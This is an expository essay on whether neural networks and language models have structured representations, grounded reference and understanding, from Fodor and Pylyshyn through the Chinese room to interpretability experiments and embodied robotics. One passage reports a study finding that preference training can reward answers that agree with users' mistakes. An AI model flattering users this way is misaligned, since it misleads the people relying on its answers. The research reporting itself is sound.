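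Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the network's state doesn't actually contain the parts. When the state is 2, 0, 0, 2, the pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 for John as lover doesn't occur anywhere in it. One could also split the sum differently, for example into 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 2. By contrast, a computer that stores AT(BOX1, b) has a copy of BOX1 in its memory, which can affect what the program does next. The objection is fair when applied to a bare list of four numbers, but it is weaker if a later part of the network does the averaging, because the network's behaviour then depends on who the lover is.

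The abstract of *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing symbols is not an alternative to symbolic theories. According to Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, Smolensky's models were supposed to avoid this dilemma by having processes that respond to structure without being classical symbol systems. Kirsh had allowed that a system might apply predicates to things systematically without containing any identifiable symbols, and he was willing to say that such a system had concepts. According to *Classicism, Connectionism, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky said that the exchange ended with neither side persuaded.

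Later experiments tested whether networks become systematic when nobody builds the structure in. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. The training included the word "jump" on its own and longer commands with other verbs. The networks then got only about 1% of longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", right, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

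In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a network with an error rate below 1% on the same test. They had trained it on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so it had to learn to combine familiar words in new ways. The network had no built-in symbols, so an ordinary network can become systematic through training, though it won't necessarily do so. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that such a network has learned to implement a symbol system, and only a study of its internal states could show whether it has.

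### Board positions inside a transformer

Language models provide a better test than the machines of the 1980s, because no programmer specifies what their internal states stand for. Most use a design called the transformer, which converts each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then changes that vector layer by layer based on the surrounding text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose vector might at first include features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

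A model could in principle produce sensible text without representing anything, by looking up stored responses. Yetman regards this as the main alternative to explaining the text in terms of representations. A look-up table covers only its entries, just as a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12. Researchers can therefore check for look-up by testing a model on new cases.

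In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of games of Othello, written as lists of moves such as E6 or B3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. At the transformer's best, 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. Li's group then retrained it without about a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it could not have been just repeating games from its training.

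The researchers next trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts a fact from the larger network's internal states. The probe used only the transformer's activity to classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the transformer had not learned the game. This establishes that the transformer's internal states covary with the state of the board. However, the probe had to be nonlinear, so it may have been computing part of the answer itself.

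Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler, linear probe worked well if it classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. They then changed the transformer's activity to switch a particular disc from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Li's group had done similar experiments, including some with positions that can't arise in a legal game. Altering the internal board to match the new position reduced the average number of errors in the predicted moves from about 2.6 to about 0.1. The model therefore uses these states to choose its moves.

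These states therefore meet Yetman's conditions for representing the board. They also meet the absence requirement in one sense, because the network never receives the board. But it does receive the whole list of moves every time, so it can recompute the position instead of storing it. A system can also have a representation without always relying on it. Late in the game, the network often selects a move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

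In 2024 Adam Karvonen got similar results with chess, where a linear probe identified about 99% of the squares correctly. The network also had internal states that varied with the players' skill, which it had to infer from the moves. When Karvonen altered these states, the network played better or worse.

Good performance alone would not have shown any of this. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is driving her usual route home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. Failing to arrive wouldn't prove that she had no map, since the map might be wrong or the road closed.

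In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York until nearly all the directions it gave were valid. When they closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, its accuracy fell to about 67%. The map they reconstructed from its answers contained impossible streets. The network had learned something about the city, but not a street map accurate enough to recover from detours.

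### Symbol-like mechanisms

Researchers have also found internal states that stand for particular things in models trained on ordinary text. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to break Claude 3 Sonnet's activity into simpler patterns. One pattern was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised it to ten times its usual strength, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. Raising a pattern for brain science changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

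Probes can also mislead. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represented a statement as true or false. The probes were right 72% to 97% of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply when the statements contained "not", and some did worse than chance. They had apparently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples.

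In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. Neither the question nor the original answer mentions Texas, so this is a better example of the absence requirement than the Othello board. The model could also apply the same step, finding a capital, to a different state.

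A system that combines representations must keep track of which ones go together. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave language models texts in which, for instance, Alice lives in one city and Bob in another. They found that the models add a kind of tag to the vector for each person and city, and that a person's tag matches the tag of their city. Swapping the tags made the models answer as if Alice and Bob had exchanged cities. Smolensky's method also marks a person's role by changing the pattern that stands for the person, but it does so by multiplication rather than by adding a tag.

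A 2025 study by Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues found something still closer to the variables of symbolic AI. They gave a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama short sequences of arbitrary words that followed a rule, such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. The model had to complete a new sequence with different words. Early components of the network marked each word as an A or a B according to its place in the pattern. Later components predicted whether an A or a B came next, and others retrieved the corresponding word. When the researchers transferred the early components' activity between texts that had the same words in different places, the model's answers changed accordingly.

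Keller and Eisenmann conclude from research of this kind that symbolic representations have emerged inside language models, although nothing in the models' architecture or training explicitly favors them. The experiments count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's fifth premise if it means that networks can't have structured representations, but they don't settle the rest of the argument. If the tags and variables work exactly like symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that the models implement a classical system. Smolensky's view gains support if symbols describe the models only approximately. So far researchers have mostly studied short patterns and simple relations, which is too little to decide between the two readings.

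A model can also handle facts it learned in training less symbolically than facts in its prompt. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed to name her son when given her name. Overall, it named the parent 79% of the time and the child 33%. This doesn't contradict the first premise, which is about the thoughts someone can have, not the facts they can recall. GPT-4 had no such trouble when the question contained the fact. But a planner like Shakey's could look up a stored statement by either of the names in it, so the facts in GPT-4's connections don't behave like a list of statements.

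Whether these models have concepts again depends on what a concept requires. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea suggests saying which features one means by "concept" and what they explain. If representations that combine freely are enough, many computer systems could have concepts. Shea's account of human thinking adds much more, including the ability to use sensory information to simulate a situation, which he thought current chatbots lacked. Kirsh's definition was closer to the free-combination requirement, although he also expected someone with the concept of a dog to recognise dogs by sight.

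### Representation and the observer

Brooks and Müller had both suggested that observers read representations into a machine. The Othello experiments are evidence that representation is not only a matter of interpretation. Nanda's group predicted what the model would do if a disc changed sides, altered the model's internal state accordingly, and found that they were right. They would have had no reason to expect this if their interpretation existed only in their minds. Haugeland's letter game had made a similar point, since only some ways of reading the tokens produced true equations. Intervention goes further because it tests whether the machine's behaviour depends on what the observer has found.

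The same experiments support Brooks's warning that people's categories may not suit a machine. Li's group looked for black and white discs because people describe the board that way, but the transformer's states were easier to read as "mine" and "yours", which depend on whose turn it is. These are deictic representations, like Pengi's "the bee chasing me now". Levinstein and Herrmann's probes are a clearer case, in which observers looked for a familiar category and found something else.

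An engineer could have run the same test on the robot Allen in 1987 by adding a false echo to its sonar map, which would have made it turn away from an obstacle that wasn't there. Allen's map is therefore a representation by the same standard as the transformer's board. But Allen could use its map only to steer for the next second, while the transformer could use its board to find the legal moves in positions it had never encountered.

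## Symbol grounding and machine understanding

Shakey could plan with statements about boxes in another room, and the Othello transformer could choose moves using a board state it was never given. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a program could do far more than either, answering every question as a person would, and still understand nothing. He was attacking "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. Newell had recently come close to this view when he wrote that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system. Searle did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

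### The Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program that Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could answer such questions too, using a script about what usually happens in restaurants.

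Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the first batch is a script, the second is a story, the third is a list of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice, he answers as well as a native speaker. He also gets stories in English and answers questions about them by understanding what he reads. To the people outside, his Chinese answers look as good as his English ones, but he doesn't understand the Chinese ones or know that they are about a hamburger.

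The argument runs as follows:

1. If strong AI is right, anything that runs the right program for Chinese understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs that program.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
4. Therefore running the program isn't enough for understanding, and strong AI is wrong.

Searle thought this held for every program, because a person could follow any set of formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean. He wrote that formal symbol manipulations have "only a syntax but no semantics". He later restated the argument as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms": programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content, so programs alone are not enough for minds. The argument depends mostly on the claim about form and content, and the room is the main evidence for that claim.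 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle was also trying to refute functionalism, the view that a state's causes and effects make it a belief or a desire, whatever material produces it.

Searle accepted that a machine could think. He regarded people as machines whose brains understand because of their "causal powers", and he allowed that something with a different chemistry might have the same powers. But he never specified which powers matter, so his account gives no way of checking whether a new machine has them.

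### Replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and the whole system, not the man alone, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

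That last step is doubtful. Suppose the rules the man memorises encode chess moves as strings of digits. He might beat a strong player without knowing that he was playing a game, but his ignorance wouldn't show that no chess was being played. Searle could object that playing chess only requires producing the right moves, while understanding requires more. He would then need a reason other than the man's ignorance to deny that the system understands.

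Searle gave two reasons for denying that any part of the man in the Chinese room understands Chinese. The first was that if input, output and a program were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it also processes information. The comparison is weak because no description of digestion has the stomach answering questions about stories. His second reason is better. The part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

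Haugeland made the systems reply more precise in his interview with Pagondiotis. A GOFAI system for Chinese would have a way to receive and send sentences, a knowledge base, a set of rules, and a processor that follows the rules. Searle takes the place of the processor. Haugeland agreed that Searle would not understand Chinese but thought this irrelevant, because "Nobody ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese." Nobody expected the circuits that executed STRIPS to know anything about boxes either. Memorising the rules doesn't help Searle, because he is still carrying out instructions whose content he never uses. The objection shows that Searle's conclusion does not follow from his ignorance of Chinese, but it gives no reason to think that the whole system understands.

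The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle pointed out that this concedes that symbol manipulation isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, receiving some Chinese symbols that come from the camera and handing out others that move the legs, without knowing where the first come from or what the second do. Here too he infers what the robot knows from what the man knows. In 1989 Harnad argued that the man can do the computer's work but not everything the robot does. He cannot do the camera's work by following rules, because turning light into signals is a physical process and not a computation.

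Another group of critics imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves, one for each connection between neurons. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. The example extends his argument to later neural networks. But a brain has trillions of connections, and nobody can picture that many pipes, so a feeling that the whole system couldn't understand Chinese is poor evidence.

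### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own, instead of one that depends on "the meanings in our heads". Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word the learner looks up leads only to more Chinese words, which Harnad called a merry-go-round.

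Someone who already speaks another language might be able to learn Chinese from the dictionary alone, though it would be very hard. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, using their own language and their knowledge of the world. The solver of Haugeland's letter game also relied on prior knowledge, because only someone who knows arithmetic can recognise it in strings of unfamiliar tokens. But someone learning Chinese as a first language could never get started with only the dictionary. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in this position.

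Defenders of symbolic AI usually answered that the symbols needed to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad agreed, but objected that they treated this as simply a matter of plugging in a camera, when most of the problem is picking out the things that symbols refer to. MYCIN's symbol for blood was connected to blood only through the doctors who used the program. Shakey did better, since its vision routine could connect the symbol BOX1 to a box on the floor, at least in SRI's specially prepared rooms.

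*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad's complaint is narrower than Searle's. Searle asked whether a machine understands, without explaining what understanding is, while Harnad asked what makes a machine's symbols mean something, whether or not the machine understands them. Searle objected to all programs, including neural networks, but Harnad objected only to symbolic ones and thought that networks could help solve the problem. Harnad himself saw less of a difference, since he used the Chinese room as his first example of the grounding problem.

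### Horses and zebras

Harnad's remedy starts from people's ability to discriminate and identify what they see. Discriminating means judging whether two things are the same and how alike they are, and identifying means giving many different things the same name. To discriminate between two horses, a system could store a copy of the pattern each one casts on its sensors and compare the copies, which Harnad called iconic representations.

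Copies are not enough to identify horses, because horses cast countless shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys. The system therefore needs to keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad called the result a categorical representation. He proposed that a neural network could learn the features by guessing names and getting feedback.

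At this stage "horse" is only a label that the system produces when it sees a horse. Harnad did not think it meant anything until the system could combine it with other names. Suppose the system has learned "stripes" in the same way, and somebody adds the definition

zebra = horse & stripes

In Harnad's example, a system that can already identify horses and stripes is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognise the first zebra it sees. "Zebra" inherits its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad thought that the rest of language could inherit it too. He wanted to use networks to connect basic names to things and a symbol system to combine those names, because he accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks could not combine representations systematically.

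Christoph Lampert and colleagues tried something close to the zebra example in 2009. They trained a program on photographs of 40 kinds of animal to detect attributes such as stripes, then gave it lists of attributes for ten other kinds, with no pictures. The program correctly identified about 40% of photographs of the new animals, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

It is less clear how the method would work for "debt" or "Tuesday", which have no typical appearance. Appearance is not quite enough even for zebras, because a horse with painted stripes fits the definition. Harnad proposed testing whether a grounded system could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He admitted that passing would not guarantee "subjective meaning", so a robot could pass his test without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

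### Haugeland's account of understanding

Haugeland thought that appeals to the biology of the brain and to a connection with perception both left out something more important. He started with intentionality, the property of being about something. A shopping list is about butter because somebody uses the word "butter" that way, so its intentionality is derived. If all intentionality were derived, there would be nothing to derive it from, so some must be original. Philosophers had long assumed that only minds have the original kind. Haugeland introduced the distinction so that people could ask whether this is true.

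His answer was that a system has original intentionality only if it can be right or wrong about things, in a way that depends on the things themselves, and takes responsibility for getting them right. He sketched this for science in general, and the history of Mercury's orbit shows what the responsibility involves:

- *Applying concepts correctly.* In 1859 a French doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier took it to be a planet inside Mercury's orbit and named it Vulcan. Other astronomers looked for it for decades, and when they kept failing, they gave up the claim. Someone who called the spot a planet without caring whether one was there would not have been making a serious claim about planets.
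- *Taking a stand on what is possible.* Under Newton's laws, Mercury's orbit can rotate only as fast as the pull of the other planets makes it. In fact, it rotates faster, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Le Verrier looked for Vulcan because he held that this could not happen without a cause. If his theory had ruled nothing out, no observation could have conflicted with it.
- *Answering for the concepts themselves.* In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the extra rotation by replacing Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. Physicists then had to be willing to give up concepts that had worked for two centuries.

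Haugeland was "quite confident" that computers cannot take responsibility. He argued that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer has to execute whichever program has the highest priority. A critic could reply that someone who refuses on grounds of conscience is also obeying a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called this "absurd, and even vile", which is not an argument. Today's chatbots refuse some instructions, withdraw claims when a search contradicts them and suggest changes to definitions that lead to contradictions, so they do much of what a responsible person does. Haugeland would have asked whether they care about being right, but he gave no test for this.

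Haugeland's conditions also seem too strict for ordinary speakers. A two-year-old who asks for milk means milk, long before having any theory to defend or give up. Haugeland required the deepest kind of responsibility only "at least sometimes and in some people", so perhaps the child can rely on adults who have it. If so, a machine that learns from what adults have written might be able to rely on them too.

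### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a machine cannot learn meaning from form alone. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks, bytes or sounds (Rhee, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, 2026). They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model that receives only form has no examples of this relation to learn from.

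In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages well with small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

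Today's language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which shows that learning from form can support useful answers about things a system has never perceived. This doesn't refute the story exactly as Bender and Koller told it, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas language models have read a great deal about bears. The claim about meaning is harder to test because it follows from the definitions. If meaning requires a link to the speaker's intention, good advice is not evidence of it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues compare seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and warn that a better model may only strengthen the illusion people had with ELIZA.

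Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, explains how a system could use words effectively without referring to anything. In the paper's example, a small girl, Amara, says something like "duck" when her grandfather wakes her. He decides she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. The sound reliably leads to a trip to the pond before she has learned that it stands for the birds. Wallis thinks language models use language only in this way, as a means of getting a response.

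His other example is chess, where a language model that continues the record "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" may be completing a familiar performance without representing any pieces. Wallis writes that Nf3 and Nc6 name the same piece at different times, but they name a white knight and a black one. The account fits chess less well than it fits Amara, because a player has to keep the two knights apart to continue the game legally, and Karvonen found a record of the pieces' positions inside a chess-playing network.

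### Reference by way of other people

Philosophers who defend language models often begin with how people refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who has heard only that Peano discovered the axioms of arithmetic can still ask when Peano was born. The question is about Peano even if he didn't discover them, because the name reached the speaker through a chain of people that leads back to him. Rhee describes two recent arguments of this kind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) hold that the words in a model's training text have such histories, so they are more than bare form. Steffen Koch (2025) argues that a model can inherit the reference of names through these chains, as people do.

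Rhee accepts this but thinks it leaves out what happens inside the model. One chain leads back from "Paris" to the French capital and another to the town in Texas, and a model has to determine which place a sentence is about. It does this from the surrounding words, using the many relations it has learned between each place and other things. Rhee concludes that models can have a derived kind of reference without understanding.

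Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a stronger view. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of knowledge.

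They hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, but he thinks the problem remains unsolved.

There is good evidence that models learn relations between words that match relations in the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the names of some colours with their red, green and blue values, and asked for the values of other colours. It did well, although it had learned from text alone. Jiaang Li and colleagues compared 12 language models with 14 models trained only on images. They found that a simple mathematical mapping could match the internal states of the two kinds of model, and that larger models matched better.

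Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this amounts to reference. If somebody mirrored a map of Europe, swapping east and west, every distance between cities would stay the same. The distances therefore cannot determine which direction "east" refers to, and something else has to connect the structure to the world.

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in 2026, proposes two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, however indirectly, and it must have survived training because it carries that information. A language model's states can meet the first condition through text, because people's dealings with the world affect what they write. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from other people, but their thoughts are still about uranium. The model's states can meet the second condition through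 fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If trainers reward correct answers about which of two cities is further north, internal states that track latitude will tend to survive, because the rewards depend on where the cities really are. The paper concludes that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

The uranium example is less helpful than it looks because a language model has learned no words from experience. On Harnad's account, people can learn about uranium from books because they have already learned words such as "metal" and "heavy" that way. In a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the human case. They could still say that reference needs only an unbroken chain, whether or not the model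 perceived anything at the beginning of it.

They support this with a thought experiment about a device that records everything people see, hear, feel and do. A network that learned to predict these recordings would connect words with sights and movements, but like a model trained on text, it would still be learning from other people's encounters with the world. It would also have learned the perceptual features that Harnad wanted, so the example shows where his view differs from theirs.

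The second condition depends on what the training rewards. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake to a correct one. Training on such preferences selects partly for information about what pleases people. The argument is stronger when developers use a computer to check the answers, as they now do when training models on mathematics and programming.

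Another objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller for successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that some controllers represent things, because they don't claim that representation requires a mind. Searle ridiculed McCarthy for writing that thermostats have beliefs, but the claim that a thermostat represents the temperature is much less surprising.

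### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues Jia and Tohmé argue that language models avoid the grounding problem instead of solving it. In their view, people have already connected words to the world through perception, action and a shared practice of giving reasons, and models use the resulting text without making any such connection themselves. They argue that a person who says that Paris is the capital of France makes a claim about a city, while a model learns only that people say this in certain contexts and repeats the pattern in new combinations.

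They compare two routes to an answer. Let *P*ₕ be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and *P*ₘ the set of claims that people find in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

*P*ₘ ⊆ *P*ₕ

which means that the model adds nothing that the person could not have found. Suppose somebody asks what plants need for photosynthesis, and the sources give light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination, the usual name for something that a model makes up. A refusal to answer is always sound, because it contains no claims.

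This definition measures answers against human sources rather than the world. A model that repeats a mistake from its sources counts as sound, and one that gives a true answer missing from them counts as hallucinating. Floridi and colleagues know this and treat it as a choice of benchmark. But the formula therefore cannot show that models depend on human grounding, because that dependence is already part of the comparison.

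The experimental evidence is mixed. Floridi and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott that models trained on images as well as text respond differently from people to what objects can be used for. They also discuss a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that points the other way. When a description or picture of a scene contained a thing, models gave the word for it a higher probability than the usual pairings of words would predict. Wu's group found components in the models that carried this information from the scene to the prediction, and disabling them made the predictions worse.

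Floridi and colleagues reply that a picture is just another representation that people have made, and they extend this argument to robots, whose sensors also deliver data. The extension goes too far, because eyes deliver signals as well. Floridi and colleagues say that people experience the world, while robots only process representations of it. That may be true, but it returns to Searle's question about understanding, and Harnad had asked only what connects a symbol to a thing.

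On the narrower question, the two sides agree about most of the facts, including that a text-trained model gets its information about Paris from people. They disagree about whether a connection to Paris that the model gets from people can be its own. A model is like the shopping list in that its words had meanings before it used them. But a model's internal states can track where cities are and affect its answers, whereas nothing inside the list responds to butter. This favours Coelho Mollo and Millière on reference, at least where training has rewarded accuracy.

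It does not show that the models understand what they write, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it does. Floridi and colleagues, like Haugeland, connect understanding with responsibility. A speaker can be asked to justify a claim, and they think only the people who build, run and use a model can answer for what it produces. One of their examples is a chatbot on Air Canada's website that gave a passenger false information about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

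## Embodiment and what later machines show about it

Brooks's answer to Harnad's question about how symbols connect to things was the physical grounding hypothesis, which he proposed in 1990. It states that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. Such a system gets all its knowledge from physical sensors and expresses all its goals as physical action. Brooks wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest," a rule that would exclude every chatbot.

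People have made several other claims with the word "embodied". *What Is Embodied Cognition (EC)?* compares a list of six views with a list of three research goals, and the two only partly match. Four claims matter most in the dispute over AI:

- An intelligent system must sense and act in the real world.
- The body's shape and materials do part of the work of producing behaviour.
- Mind, body and world form one system.
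- Cognition is the way a living body makes sense of its surroundings in order to stay alive.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the others. For example, a robot can have real sensors and motors but a stiff body that doesn't make it any easier to control.

### Sensing and acting in the real world

Brooks distinguished situated systems from embodied ones. A situated system responds to its current surroundings, not to a description of them. An embodied system has a body, and its actions immediately change what it senses. His example of a situated system without a body is an airline reservation system, which deals with a constant stream of requests. A factory robot that sprays paint is his example of an embodied system that is not situated, because it repeats the same movements whatever is in front of it.

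One of Brooks's two reasons for insisting on bodies was that researchers fool themselves less when they have to build a real robot. Puzzles that had seemed to require symbolic reasoning rarely came up in practice, while details of perception and movement that had looked trivial became major obstacles. Brooks admitted in a footnote that a builder can still cheat by simplifying the room. His argument is good advice about method, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body, since Etzioni's softbot, a software agent, also faced real surprises inside an operating system.

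Brooks also thought machines needed bodies because only physical contact with the world could stop the regress in Harnad's dictionary, where every symbol is defined by other symbols. Whether he was right depends on whether a machine can connect to the world through other people's words.

### Letting the body do the work

In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs that walked down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or electronics. Gravity supplied the energy, and the length and weight of the legs produced the steps. Honda's humanoid Asimo worked very differently, with motors driving 26 separate joint movements. Clark (2008), in *The Active Body*, called it an incredible feat of engineering but far from energy efficient. Engineers compare walkers by their specific cost of transport:

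cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

In 2005 Steve Collins and colleagues reported a powered robot, based on McGeer's idea, that used 0.2 units of energy per unit of weight and distance, about the same as a person. They estimated Asimo's figure at 3.2, sixteen times as much. Unlike their robot, which could only walk, Asimo could also climb stairs and carry things.

The layout of a sensor can also simplify processing. When a fly moves forward, things beside it sweep across its view faster than things ahead. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, explain that the facets of the fly's eye are closer together towards the front, which compensates for the difference. The fly can therefore use the same simple motion-detecting circuit across the whole eye.

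Haugeland's example was a robot that has to put a key in a lock. With precise modelling, it would measure where the lock is and how the key sits in its hand, calculate a path, and move its arm exactly along it. If the keyhole is, say, 2 millimetres wide, an error of a millimetre or two at any stage makes the key hit the plate. Alternatively, the robot could hold the key loosely, with a funnel around the keyhole. If the funnel is 2 centimetres across, the robot only has to push the key somewhere into it. The sloping sides guide the key and the loose grip lets it shift until it slides in, so the robot needs no record of exactly where the keyhole is.

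Factory engineers already used this trick. In the 1970s the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts developed a springy wrist that let a robot arm fit pegs into bevelled holes despite small position errors. But somebody has to make the funnel or bevel the hole first, and a robot that opens strangers' front doors has to work with the locks already on them.

Engineers can also move work from the body back to the controller. Early versions of Digit, a walking robot from Agility Robotics, had fibreglass springs. Someone writing on the company's behalf explained in the comments on Brooks's 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that motors and software could now produce the springiness instead. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas owes its agility largely to model predictive control, in which a program uses a model of the robot to predict the effects of possible movements a moment ahead.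 A short-range model of the robot's own body proved very useful for running and jumping, although Brooks had said that models get in the way of simple behaviour.

### Haugeland's single system

In *Mind embodied and embedded* (1995), Haugeland argued that mind, body and world are so mixed together that it is a mistake to treat them as separate things that interact. He called this "intimacy", and it is a much stronger claim than that bodies are helpful. Descartes had held that the mind was a separate substance. Few scientists still believed that, but many kept the division in another form. Lorenz (2026), in *Computers as Brains*, attributes one such form to the comparison of the brain with a computer, in which the brain is the body's control organ.

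Haugeland took his method from Simon and used it against him. Simon held that a complex system divides into parts where the interactions are weak. A university department, for example, is a part because its members deal with one another constantly and send the dean only short reports. Simon also observed that an ant's winding path across a beach owes more to the beach than to the ant. Haugeland concluded that if the ant responds continually to every bump, anyone who wants to understand its path should treat ant and beach as "an integrated unit", a phrase in the passages collected in *from Having Thought* (2008). He thought the nerves between brain and fingers also carry too many detailed signals in both directions to count as a boundary between a mind that gives orders and a body that obeys.

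Haugeland's boldest example was a drive from Berkeley to San Jose. He takes the right road, stays on it and gets off at the end. Without a road to follow, a driver would need a stored map or a list of turns, which everyone would count as part of the driver's mind. Haugeland concluded that the road is also part of his ability to get to San Jose, because it does the same job.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that being connected to something does not make it part of you. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reply that Haugeland claimed he and the road together make up a third thing, not that the road became part of him. They admit that close connection isn't enough, since a bungee jumper is closely connected to the cord and nobody believes the cord thinks. They add Haugeland's condition that the whole system must take responsibility for getting things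 right, which is at least as hard to apply to a road as to a computer.

Haugeland granted that the right way to divide a system depends on what one wants to understand. A cognitivist can therefore use the combined system to explain the drive and still study the driver's brain separately. His argument about nerves has clearer consequences. If there is no simple boundary between a mind and its hands, a robot should stay clumsy when engineers connect it to a general-purpose "brain" through a narrow set of commands.

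### Living bodies

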